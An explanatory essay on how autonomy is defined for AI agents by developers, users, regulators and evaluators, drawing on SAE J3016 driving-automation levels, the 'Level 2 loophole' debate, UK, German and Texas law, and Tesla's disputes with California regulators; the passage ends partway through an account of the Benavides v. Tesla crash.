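# Whose definition of autonomy governs AI agents: the developer's, the user's or the law's

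## What autonomy means for an AI agent, and who gets to define it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools, over several steps, to reach a goal. It might file expenses, repair a program or answer a bank's customers. Its autonomy is, roughly, how much of this it does without human involvement. That definition is too loose when something depends on the answer, because the people who need a precise one look at different facts. Developers describe the role they designed for the human. Users decide how much of that role they actually play. Legislators set legal thresholds for human involvement, courts ask after an accident who could have prevented it, and evaluators measure what the agent can do without human help.

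Two papers disagree about whether a self-driving vehicle is autonomous. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give it as an obvious example of full autonomy, since it makes decisions and carries them out without human approval. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) does not classify the vehicle as autonomous if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. Its taxonomy reserves the word for agents over which nobody retains authority. Both usages are valid because they serve different purposes. Reed and colleagues write about regulated firms and need to know when a process no longer includes a human decision, while the taxonomy sorts agents by whose mandate they act under.

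### How an AI agent works

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an AI agent runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, calls a tool (such as a program that searches a database or sends an email), reads the result and chooses again, until it reaches the goal or needs human input.

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes an agent that submits receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, categorises the expense and submits it through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent, which has no information about the cap, may pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. If the traveller agrees, it adjusts its plan to take account of the policy and continues. The practical difference from older automation is that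 nobody scripted this response to the flag in advance.

An agent's autonomy depends a good deal on the software around the model. Anthropic counts four components: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates), the tools, and the environment (the product in which the agent runs and the files and systems it can reach). In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) do not count a system without a loop as an agent. They place approval checkpoints, where the agent must stop for a person, in the harness. Whether an agent has to ask for approval is therefore often a setting in ordinary software, which someone can change without touching the model.

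Engineers more or less agree that an AI agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal, which is how Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, defines it. They agree less on the rest of the definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) sets two company definitions side by side. OpenAI's agents are "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while in Anthropic's the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's definition makes independence part of being an agent, so a system that asks before every step fits it awkwardly. Anthropic's definition is about what chooses the steps and leaves open whether a person approves them.

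*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) surveyed eleven regulatory instruments and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. Most existing laws cover agents through broader terms such as "AI system".

### Four things that "autonomy" mixes

When people call an agent autonomous, they may mean any of the following:

- Capability: what the agent can do, whether or not anyone lets it do so alone.
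- Permission: what the agent may do without asking.
- Range of actions: what its tools and access put within reach, such as the records it can read and the systems it can change.
- Independence from people: how small a part any person plays while the agent works.

A house-sitter might know how to repair a boiler, need the owners' consent before spending money, have keys to the house but not the garage, and hear from the owners every two weeks. How autonomous the house-sitter is depends on which of these facts you consider. Each can also change without the others changing. For example, the owners could call every evening without handing over the garage keys.

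The split between capability and permission is the easiest to defend, because organisations already apply it to their employees. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil staff, gives the example of an employee who is able to do a task but still has to seek approval first. Under the framework, a reviewer assesses an agent's capability, which sets the most freedom the company could sensibly grant, and then decides separately how much to grant. A very capable agent can therefore get less freedom than a weaker one working within a narrow task.

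An agent's capability is also separate from its range of actions. Osmond and Jego observe that a state-of-the-art model that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older model that runs in a loop with write access to a database has plenty. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with regulated settings, adds that the information an agent can access limits it as much as the list of actions open to it. It also gives a practical reason to keep range separate from independence, which is that some rules restrict the data and systems an agent may touch, while others reserve certain decisions for a human. An agent could follow every rule on data access and still take a decision that the law reserves for a person.

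*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its "agency", the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. The paper compares an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background of an application without supervision with one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback. By the paper's definitions, the calculator agent has more autonomy but less agency, because its short list of tools restricts its capacity to carry out intentions.

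Published schemes tend to separate two or three of the four and combine the rest. Zheng and colleagues separate capability from permission, but their permission scale also tracks how closely a person supervises. In the World Economic Forum article *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, Larsen (2025) rates a robot vacuum cleaner as medium in autonomy and low in "authority", which covers both permissions and system access. This overlap is hardest to avoid in schemes that give each agent a single level. Some of these are modelled on the six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, in the engineering standard SAE J3016.

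An agent's independence from people can be divided into designed and exercised autonomy. Designed autonomy is how far the developer intends the agent to work without a human, as stated in its design and documentation. Exercised autonomy is how far the agent works without a human in an actual deployment. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by design, as the extent to which the developer means the agent to operate without its user's involvement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead calls autonomy "an emergent characteristic of a deployment", shaped jointly by the model's behaviour, the user's habits of oversight and the product's design. The two definitions mostly describe different things. A developer can state designed autonomy before selling the agent, but exercised autonomy can be observed only in use.

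(A smaller trap: for Feng and colleagues a "user" may be another AI agent. An agent that consults a second agent at every step then has low autonomy in their sense, though no person has looked at anything.)

Osmond and Jego object to describing autonomy in degrees at all. They argue that agentic autonomy is structural, the move from a single pass through the model to a continuing loop with tools, and they think regulators who speak of "levels" misunderstand the mechanism. They have a point that a system either has this loop or lacks it. But two agents with identical loops can differ enormously in how often a person steps in, which is a matter of degree. Their objection is therefore a reason not to use a sliding scale to decide what counts as an agent, but a much weaker reason not to use one to describe how people supervise it.

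### An invented example: the lender's agent

The following case is invented but plausible. *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI 'Still Too Much'?* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that AI is starting to arrange late payments under lenders' rules and help borrowers choose a hardship programme, while staff review cases where the borrower still can't afford the terms. *Carrington's $200B in servicing goes AI-native with Kastle deal* (Lee, 2026) describes a mortgage servicer, a company that collects loan payments, whose contact centres will use AI agents "either autonomously or as assistants" to staff.

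In the invented case, a lender buys an agent from a vendor to handle requests to postpone loan payments. The agent reads each request, checks the account, grants or refuses the request, and writes to the customer. According to the vendor's manual, an employee approves every refusal. In practice, one employee approves 200 refusals a day, spending ten seconds on each. At weekends the lender turns on automatic approval, which lets the agent act without a person confirming its actions.

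The manual is evidence of designed autonomy. The ten seconds and the weekend setting are evidence of exercised autonomy, and the setting also changes what the agent is permitted to do. Ten seconds is long enough to read a name and press a button, but probably too short to look through an account's history. None of these facts shows how capable the agent is, because an agent with excellent judgement about hardship and one with terrible judgement could both run under this arrangement. Only a test of their decisions would tell them apart.

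### Who defines autonomy, and for what purpose

The vendor is the developer in this example, the lender is the deployer, and the employee who supervises the agent is its user. These names vary between texts. The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and uses "deployer" for an organisation in the lender's position. Reed and colleagues call that organisation the "user", and use "deployer" for a business between the developer and the user that adapts the model. A sentence about what "the deployer" must do can therefore refer to a different company depending on the text.

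A developer needs a definition of autonomy to decide which actions wait for a person, what that person sees, and what to promise in the manual. But as Reed and colleagues put it, developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not how customers will use the models, while the firms that use them know the use but may never hear about the limitations. The vendor in the example has no particular reason to know about the ten seconds.

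The deployer needs a definition for its internal decisions. Zheng and colleagues want explicit levels because without them an organisation struggles to decide how much oversight an agent requires, how much risk is acceptable and who is accountable. The lender needs a definition that its risk committee can approve, and one based on the inner workings of a particular model would quickly be out of date.

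Users need to know when to step in. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of their role beside an agent, and some misunderstood when they had to take over. Some hesitated to give instructions at all because they could not tell how much the agent would do. A numbered autonomy level would not have helped these people much, because they needed to know what would happen after they gave an instruction.

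Legislators and regulators use a definition to decide which systems and firms a rule covers. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation has so far assumed that humans inside the regulated firm know the risks of an activity and can control them, and that autonomous AI weakens both assumptions. Regulators therefore want a definition that identifies when those assumptions stop holding. In *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, raises the more basic concern that policymakers need consistent terms before they can sort systems by autonomy, domain or scale of impact. Some governments already write these distinctions into guidance. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), lists limits on an agent's autonomy alongside limits on its access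 to tools and data, and separately asks organisations to define checkpoints for human approval.

Courts probably have the least use for a general definition. They decide one dispute at a time, and what the vendor and the lender each knew and did may matter more than any label. Evaluators have the most use for one, because two laboratories' scores can't be compared if they mean different systems by "agent", or if only one lets a person answer the agent's questions.

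Reed and colleagues use "recipient" for someone who experiences an AI system's action but has no part in producing it. Recipients get no say in defining autonomy. In the example, the recipient is the borrower, who has only the letter.

### Four senses of "governs"

To ask whose definition governs an agent is to ask at least four questions.

Whoever runs a naming scheme decides which word or number is attached to an agent. Osmond and Jego report that the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents. Under that definition, a single agent with powerful tools doesn't qualify, however little anyone supervises it.

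The wording of the statute or regulation decides which definition triggers legal duties. A single agent that does not fit the Supervisor's label can still be an "AI system" under the AI Act. Where a law has its own definition, a vendor cannot take a product outside that law's scope by calling it an assistant.

Unlike duties, which exist before anything goes wrong, blame is assigned after harm on the basis of conduct. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for a human agent's acts or a machine's failure is not absolute, and depends on which risks people could foresee and what precautions they took. On that approach, a manual's statement about autonomy is one piece of evidence among several, as is the record of how long an employee spent on each approval.

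A test result depends on the definition of autonomy in the evaluator's protocol. Anthropic points out that the evaluator METR's test of long tasks captures what a model can do in an idealised setting, with no human interaction and no real-world consequences. Feng and colleagues propose starting with no help, then adding human involvement round by round until the agent passes. An agent that needs a single approval to finish its task could fail a test that forbids help but pass in the second round of theirs.

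People can also link these senses deliberately. A legislature can write an engineering body's classes into a statute, so that the label triggers a legal duty. A sales contract can require the lender to follow the manual, which gives the vendor's description weight in a later dispute over blame. Without such a link, a definition that settles one of the four questions leaves the other three open.

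## Driving automation levels: classes that the manufacturer assigns

The six driving automation levels come from SAE J3016, which SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued in January 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is a joint text with the International Organization for Standardization. A successor has been in preparation since August 2023, according to the German standards institute DIN's project page, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

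Driving automation levels describe how the manufacturer intended to divide the work of driving between the car and a person, though people often read them as a scale of how well the car drives itself. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be designed autonomy.

### The driving task and its parts

To divide up the work of driving, SAE International first defines it exactly. The "dynamic driving task" is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic, including steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling. It excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel. A car can therefore perform the whole driving task even if a passenger sets its destination. The choice of destination, so important in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, has no effect on the level.

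"Object and event detection and response" covers two of these activities, watching and responding. A driver does both by seeing a dog near the kerb, recognising that it may run out, and braking.

"Fallback" is the response when something fails or the car is leaving the conditions it was designed for. Whoever is responsible for the fallback either takes over the driving or brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Driving and fallback are separate abilities, so a system might handle an hour of motorway traffic well but be unable to get round a crash scene at the end of it.

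The "operational design domain" is the conditions the manufacturer designed the system to work in, such as road type, weather, speed and time of day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

### Five questions and six levels

Five questions then sort any driving feature:

1. Does the system handle either steering or speed on a sustained basis? If not, it is Level 0.
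2. Does it handle both at the same time? If not, it is Level 1.
3. Does it also do all the detecting and responding? If not, it is Level 2.
4. Does it also perform the fallback? If not, it is Level 3.
5. Does it work only within a limited operational design domain? If so, it is Level 4, and otherwise Level 5.

| SAE level | Steering and speed | Detection and response | Fallback | Design domain | Person in the car |
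|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited | Driver |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited | Driver |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Person | Limited | Fallback-ready user |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited | Passenger |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited | Passenger |

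Automatic emergency braking doesn't count as "sustained" automation because it acts only for a moment. Conventional cruise control doesn't count either, because it holds a speed but doesn't respond to other traffic. A car with no other automation is Level 0.

The person's job changes most between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2 the driver has to watch the road and catch whatever the system misses, without waiting for a warning. At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must stay "receptive", which means able to notice a request to intervene, or an obvious fault such as a burst tyre, and then take over. SAE International compares this to noticing a fire alarm, which a person can do without monitoring it. A Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after it issues a request to intervene.

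At Level 4, nobody has to respond to the car's alerts. A motorway feature may warn the person in the driver's seat that the exit is coming up, but if that person is asleep, the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition.

### Why no test can settle the level

SAE International states in the heading of section 8.2 that driving automation levels are "assigned, rather than measured". No complete set of tests could conclusively identify or verify a feature's level, because the level expresses the manufacturer's design intent, including the role it expects people to play.

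The manufacturer assigns the level because not all five questions can be answered by observing the car. Anyone can see whether a car steers, but whose job it is to notice a cyclist depends on how the manufacturer divided the work. A car might notice every cyclist for a thousand miles even though its manufacturer always assumed that a driver was watching too. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, considers a Level 2 car that crosses the United States without a single intervention. The car is still Level 2 if the manufacturer's design relies on a supervisor to step in when needed.

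In *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety*, researchers at the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, whose work informed the standard, developed a method for sorting features into the levels. They noted that they would need each manufacturer's description of how to use the feature properly to apply the method correctly.

SAE's own cases show that a feature's level doesn't depend on how attentive the person in the driver's seat is. If that person falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving, nobody can answer a request to intervene, so in practice the car has lost its fallback. By SAE's rule, the sleeper is still the fallback-ready user and the feature is still Level 3. In another case, a manufacturer tests a feature designed for Level 4 on public roads, with a safety driver who watches throughout and intervenes when necessary. This looks exactly like Level 2 to an onlooker, but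 SAE calls that classification incorrect because the manufacturer needs the safety driver for the test and does not intend the finished product to need one.

The class stays the same even if the driver falls asleep, because you need a fixed account of who was supposed to do what before you can describe anyone as failing to do it. If falling asleep changed the class, the driver would no longer hold the role they were neglecting. SAE International makes the point about Level 1, where a driver who fails to monitor the road "still has the role of driver".

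Manufacturers aren't completely free to choose a level, though. The roles follow from the design together with the instructions to the user, and facts about the design can contradict a label. A feature designed to rely occasionally on a remote person to perform the fallback doesn't meet the definition of Level 4, and SAE puts it at Level 3. A feature designed for Level 5 doesn't automatically lose that level when it encounters one road it can't handle, because it has only failed to perform as designed.

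### Features, rankings and fractions

A level applies to the feature that is engaged, not to the vehicle. SAE International describes a car that offers Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 highway feature, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and that runs at Level 0 when the driver switches all of them off. Calling it "a Level 4 car" would be accurate only while the valet parking feature is engaged.

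The levels are also nominal, meaning the numbers name classes and do not rank them by merit, sophistication or order of deployment. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 feature that copes with open roads and bad weather is technically much harder to build. SAE therefore wants an accurate description of a feature to give both its level and its operational design domain, except at Levels 0 and 5, which have no domain limits.

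SAE acknowledges that the person's role and the conditions of use are conceptually independent, and that it combined them into one set of numbers for simplicity. Levels 4 and 5 divide the work between person and car identically and differ only in where the car can go, so even this very careful scheme measures more than independence from people.

The levels also cannot be fractional, so there is no Level 2.5. A Level 3 feature that can stop itself safely in most situations is not a "partial Level 4", because its design still relies on a person at least some of the time and a Level 4 design never does.

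People often break these rules. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found suppliers advertising "L2+" systems and argue that the numbers are widely read as a ranking, regardless of how the standard defines them. Their main evidence is a single workshop with seven experts, which can't show how common the misreading is. Their review of owner's manuals is stronger evidence, because whether a manual uses the levels can be checked directly. The manuals they examined for Level 2 systems, including those from Tesla, Ford, BMW and Nissan, used brand names and left out the levels. SAE mentions the manual as a place to explain a feature's proper use and limits. A buyer may therefore learn a system's level from an advertisement and the driver's role from a manual that doesn't mention the level.

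(Specialists slip too. Kim and colleagues put lane keeping assistance at Level 1, although SAE excludes it by name as a momentary intervention. They describe it as keeping the car centred, which sounds more like lane centring, a feature that SAE does place at Level 1.)

SAE International also calls the levels "technical rather than legal", and warns that words such as "driver" and "operate" may have different meanings in law. It avoids the word "control" because legal phrases like "actual physical control" mean something very different from an engineer's control loops. Someone SAE defines as a passenger could still be the driver under a traffic law.

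### Why SAE rejects the word "autonomous"

SAE lists "autonomous" as a deprecated term and explains why in section 7.1.1. Robotics and AI researchers have long used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. This original sense already combined two things, ability and authority, which correspond closely to what an agent's designers would call capability and permission. Over time, people broadened the word to cover everything an automated system does, until it meant much the same as "automated".

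SAE International objects that this looser usage hides whether a vehicle depends on anyone outside it. It says a vehicle that needs outside communication or cooperation for important functions should be called cooperative rather than autonomous. The levels don't measure this dependence. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 4 vehicle meets unannounced roadworks, requests help from a remote human and receives a new path around them. The vehicle is still Level 4 because it does all the driving, even though it needed outside help.

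People also disagree about which levels count as "autonomous". Some reserve the word for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some American states have defined it in law as roughly Level 3 and above. Two people can therefore agree that a car is autonomous but disagree about whether anyone has to watch the road.

SAE's last reason is that autonomy in law means the capacity for self-governance, which no automated car has, since even the most advanced system runs on algorithms and obeys its users' commands. The point about algorithms is weak because it would apply to any software. The stronger point is that these systems obey commands, which is also true of AI agents. A lender's agent that answers thousands of customers without supervision is still doing a job that the lender gave it and can take away. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* uses "autonomy" in nearly the legal sense. Most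 developers who advertise an autonomous agent mean something much weaker, usually that it can work for a while before anyone has to check on it.

### The objection that manufacturers classify themselves

If the level depends on the manufacturer's intent, and legal duties depend on the level, the manufacturer can choose its own duties. William Widen, a law professor, and Koopman raised this objection in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021). They were writing about the test version of "Full Self-Driving", which Tesla had released to selected customers for use on public roads. California's rules for autonomous vehicles applied only to Level 3 and above, and Tesla presented the feature as Level 2.

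Koopman calls this the "Level 2 loophole". A Level 4 test vehicle with a safety driver and a Level 2 car with a supervisor look the same from outside, because in both, a person watches the automation and is supposed to intervene. The difference is "essentially in the mind of the manufacturer". A company that chooses Level 2 avoids the many state laws that start at Level 3 and has a person to blame for a crash. Koopman adds that a company might even claim Level 2 for a robotaxi with nobody in it, on the grounds that a remote supervisor is watching it, perhaps along with nine other vehicles. J3016 gives a Level 2 driver the job of completing the detection and response, but it doesn't require the manufacturer to show that anyone could do that job for ten vehicles at once.

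Widen and Koopman's reply to Tesla accepts the design-intent rule and uses it against the company. Tesla publicly described the system as designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which Widen and Koopman match phrase by phrase to the definition of Level 4. Under section 8.2, the presence of a test driver doesn't reduce the level, and they argue that Tesla's customers were effectively test drivers. Tesla had told California's regulator that the system's current capability was rooted in Level 2, but they answer that current capability is irrelevant because the standard bases the level on design intent. They add that if Tesla denied intending Level 4, its "Full Self-Driving" marketing was misleading.

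I would not call the argument conclusive.

The same Tesla text described hardware for full self-driving "in the future" and made unsupervised use conditional on proven reliability and regulatory approval. Tesla could answer that it designed the current version for supervised use and intended only a later version to operate unsupervised. J3016 gives no rule for deciding when an intention applies, or for choosing between a company's sales page and its letters to a regulator. The design-intent rule can therefore expose a label that contradicts the company's own documents, but it is much less useful when the company keeps those documents consistent.

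In section 8.1, SAE International defends J3016 as a convention for clear communication that imposes no requirements and implies no judgement of a system's performance. A reader may conclude that a feature does not meet the definition of Level 4, but not that it is therefore "non-compliant" or "unsafe". On this view, a manufacturer that picks Level 2 is not evading the standard, which imposes no duties.

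This defence of the standard is mostly right, and Koopman even builds on it. His blog post *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021) accuses the industry of promoting J3016 as a basis for safety regulation although it is explicitly not a safety standard. But SAE can't entirely disown the legal use, because it lists answering questions of scope for laws and regulations among the purposes of the levels. It also took most of the levels from a German federal institute's report titled "Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation". When SAE announced the 2021 edition, it called J3016 the industry's most-cited reference for driving automation "capabilities", although the levels record intent.

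Once a law cites the levels, the disclaimer is no longer enough. Engineers who want a shared vocabulary can take a manufacturer's word for its intentions, since little depends on a wrong answer. But when the levels set a legal threshold, the manufacturer supplies the fact that decides whether the law applies to it. Someone else then needs to be able to check or overrule the manufacturer's claim, and J3016 provides for neither.

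Lawmakers could keep the levels and add a check on the manufacturer's choice. American federal guidance from 2016 included a limited one. According to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, manufacturers would determine their own level, and the federal road safety agency would review the choice and advise them if it disagreed. Advice is a fairly weak check on a company with a commercial reason to prefer a lower level.

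The alternative is to base the duty on something an outsider can observe. In *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation & Trust*, Widen and Koopman (2022) propose that the law distinguish test platforms from production vehicles instead of relying on J3016. Koopman has since proposed treating a vehicle as autonomous if it has a remote connection that permits control over its motion, whatever level the manufacturer claims. An inspector can find such a connection without asking what anyone intended. This rule would cover some vehicles that nobody meant to run without a driver, but that seems acceptable because manufacturers couldn't avoid the rule by claiming a different level.

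### The lender's employee under the design-intent rule

In the invented lender's case, the manual makes an employee the approver, but that employee spends only ten seconds on each refusal. Under a rule like section 8.2, the employee would still count as the approver, just as the sleeping user still counts as the fallback. The agent's class would stay the same even if the employee approved the whole queue unread. If a borrower asked whether a person approves refusals, the vendor could truthfully say that it had designed the agent that way, but this would not tell the borrower how the lender had handled the letter.

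The weekends are harder to classify. A level belongs to the engaged feature, so automatic approval would count as a second feature with its own class, in which nobody approves anything. This classification works if the vendor built the setting and described it. But if the manual mentions only approval by an employee, the software permits what the instructions rule out. J3016 derives roles from the design and the instructions together, and has no rule for conflicts between them.

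The comparison with cars is also limited because a Level 2 car acts and the driver corrects it, often within a second or two, whereas the lender's agent waits for the employee to press a button. The employee's ten seconds are therefore due more to the lender's staffing than to the limits of human reflexes.

Attention is a problem in both cases. Koopman imagines a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row, and doubts that any supervisor would be ready to brake when it runs the thousandth. An employee who has seen hundreds of sound refusals has similarly little reason to open the next file. Koopman thinks that telling people to pay attention doesn't solve this, and that the automation should check whether they are attentive and restrict its use when they aren't. The vendor could similarly disable the approve button until the employee has opened the account history. Adding a warning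 to the manual instead would define the employee's role more sharply but probably wouldn't change the ten seconds.

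## How legislators, regulators and courts treated the driving levels

SAE International calls its levels technical rather than legal, which left legislators, regulators and judges to decide what weight to give them. Britain and Germany wrote their own tests. Texas and the American federal road safety agency put the level numbers into their rules. A California regulator and a Florida jury dealt with Tesla, which classed its features as Level 2 but gave them names that suggested more automation. The manufacturer's level decided the outcome only where a rule attached a consequence to the number. Elsewhere it was evidence about who was supposed to watch the road, and it didn't always help the manufacturer.

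### Britain and Germany write their own tests

The basic definitions in the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* don't use SAE's numbered levels. Under section 1, a vehicle travels "autonomously" when its equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A Level 2 car doesn't meet this definition while its driver does the job SAE describes, because the driver is watching the road in order to intervene. A Level 3 car can meet it, because its user only has to respond to a request to take over. The individual monitoring the vehicle doesn't have to be inside it, so a company that claimed to have a remote supervisor ready to brake its robotaxi would be conceding that the robotaxi was not travelling autonomously.

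To be authorised as an automated vehicle, a vehicle must also pass a two-part "self-driving test". Someone must have designed or adapted it with the intention that a feature will let it travel autonomously, and it must be capable of doing so safely and legally. J3016 covers only the first part. The Secretary of State (the responsible minister) judges the second part for particular locations and circumstances, guided by a statement of safety principles that must aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". The manufacturer's intention is therefore necessary for authorisation but not sufficient.

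If the driver of a Level 2 car falls asleep on a motorway, SAE still classes the sleeper as the driver and the feature as Level 2. On a literal reading of section 1, the car is travelling autonomously, because its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring. It still fails the self-driving test, because its manufacturer didn't intend it to travel that way and it can't do so safely. The British definition of "autonomously" therefore depends on what people are actually doing, while authorisation depends on the car's design and capability.

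An authorisation records each feature as either "user-in-charge" or "no-user-in-charge". Shakespeare Martineau, a law firm, quotes the official explanation that a user-in-charge feature can drive itself for only part of a journey and therefore needs an individual. Under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, that individual commits no offence through how the vehicle drives while the feature is engaged, subject to limits in section 48. Responsibility goes to an "authorised self-driving entity", which must ensure that the vehicle continues to pass the test. If the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, the minister can suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

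The minister must also require, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the vehicle can handle a user's failure to take over when prompted. This British requirement would cover a sleeping user, who at SAE's Level 3 leaves the car without its fallback.

These rules also make Koopman's "Level 2 loophole" less attractive, because the higher class brings a benefit as well as duties. A manufacturer that describes its feature as driver assistance avoids the authorisation process, but its customers remain ordinary drivers and get no protection under section 47. How well this works in practice is unknown. In May 2026 the official text still listed sections 1 to 17 as not in force, and the minister can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved the safety principles.

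A 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act defines a vehicle with an "autonomous driving function" as one that can perform the driving task without a human driver in a defined operating area. Even a vehicle that meets this definition must have "technical supervision", a human who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres from outside.

A 2017 German amendment covers cars that drive themselves only part of the time. It treats the person who activates the automated driving function as the driver, even while that person isn't steering. The law lets this driver look away from the traffic but requires them to stay ready to take over. A person reading email in a Level 3 traffic jam is a driver in Germany, while the British Act would make the same person a user-in-charge, who is responsible for much less. The SAE level is the same in both countries, so it can't determine the person's legal role.

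### Texas and the federal crash reports borrow the numbers

A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 2807, requires companies to get state authorisation before they operate vehicles commercially without a human driver. The law uses SAE Levels 4 and 5 to define which vehicles it covers, which gives the manufacturer's classification legal force. But the rule also depends on whether anyone is driving, which an inspector can see, so a company would find it hard to avoid the requirement by classifying a truck with no driver as Level 2.

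Since 2021, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, has required companies to report crashes involving Level 2 systems as well as Levels 3 to 5. Companies assign the level themselves and must report fewer kinds of crash at Level 2, so the label affects how much they disclose, but choosing Level 2 doesn't exempt them from the order.

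The order also applies if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company can't omit a crash on the grounds that the automation switched off just before impact. This is a sensible way to collect data because the agency can learn of a crash without first settling who was driving.

### California's regulator and Tesla's product names

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses car manufacturers and dealers, and it used that power against Tesla's advertising. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla's website had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since May 2021. It also described trips that need "no action" from the person in the driver's seat. The DMV alleged that these statements were misleading because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles then and still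 cannot.

Widen and Koopman had argued that Tesla's marketing was misleading unless the company intended a Level 4 feature. The DMV in effect pursued that point by comparing the advertising with what the cars could do, so it did not need to prove what Tesla intended or assign a level. The comparison was easier because Tesla itself maintained that a driver must supervise the cars.

WardsAuto reports that Tesla called the term "self-driving" aspirational rather than deceptive, and argued that an order to drop the names would infringe its right to free speech. Tesla also said that the DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, which it took as implicit approval. The aspiration argument would carry some weight under J3016, which sets a system's level by its design intent. It is much weaker in advertising, because customers are deciding whether to buy a car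 that exists now.

An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and ruled for the DMV that November. The judge wrote that the name Autopilot belongs to "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading customers through deliberate ambiguity (quoted in Electrek, 2026), and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin.

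By 17 February 2026, when the California DMV published *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, Tesla had complied by no longer using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and it had kept its licences. It had already changed "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Buyers would learn more about the driver's role from the word "Supervised" than from a level number, since few people know what Level 2 requires of them.

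Tesla is contesting the finding in the Los Angeles County Superior Court. Its complaint, dated 13 February, asks the court to vacate the order, which it says "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled Tesla a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). One of its main arguments is that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. The administrative judge had said that the agency may "act affirmatively to prevent deceptive advertising", as quoted by the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy. If the court accepts that view, a regulator can win by comparing the product names with the facts about the car, without evidence of what any driver believed.

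Private buyers have had less success. Tesla customers in California sued over similar claims about self-driving and won permission to proceed as a class, in one case on behalf of many buyers. A federal appeals court threw out that permission in October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court did so because there was not enough proof that all the members had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The court did not find the statement true. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

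### Benavides v. Tesla: a level that nobody disputed

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot's speed was limited to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which hit two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

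The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning of them and never engaged its emergency brakes. Autopilot aborted about 1.65 seconds before the collision and showed a visual alert, which the driver was unlikely to see because he was looking at the floor.

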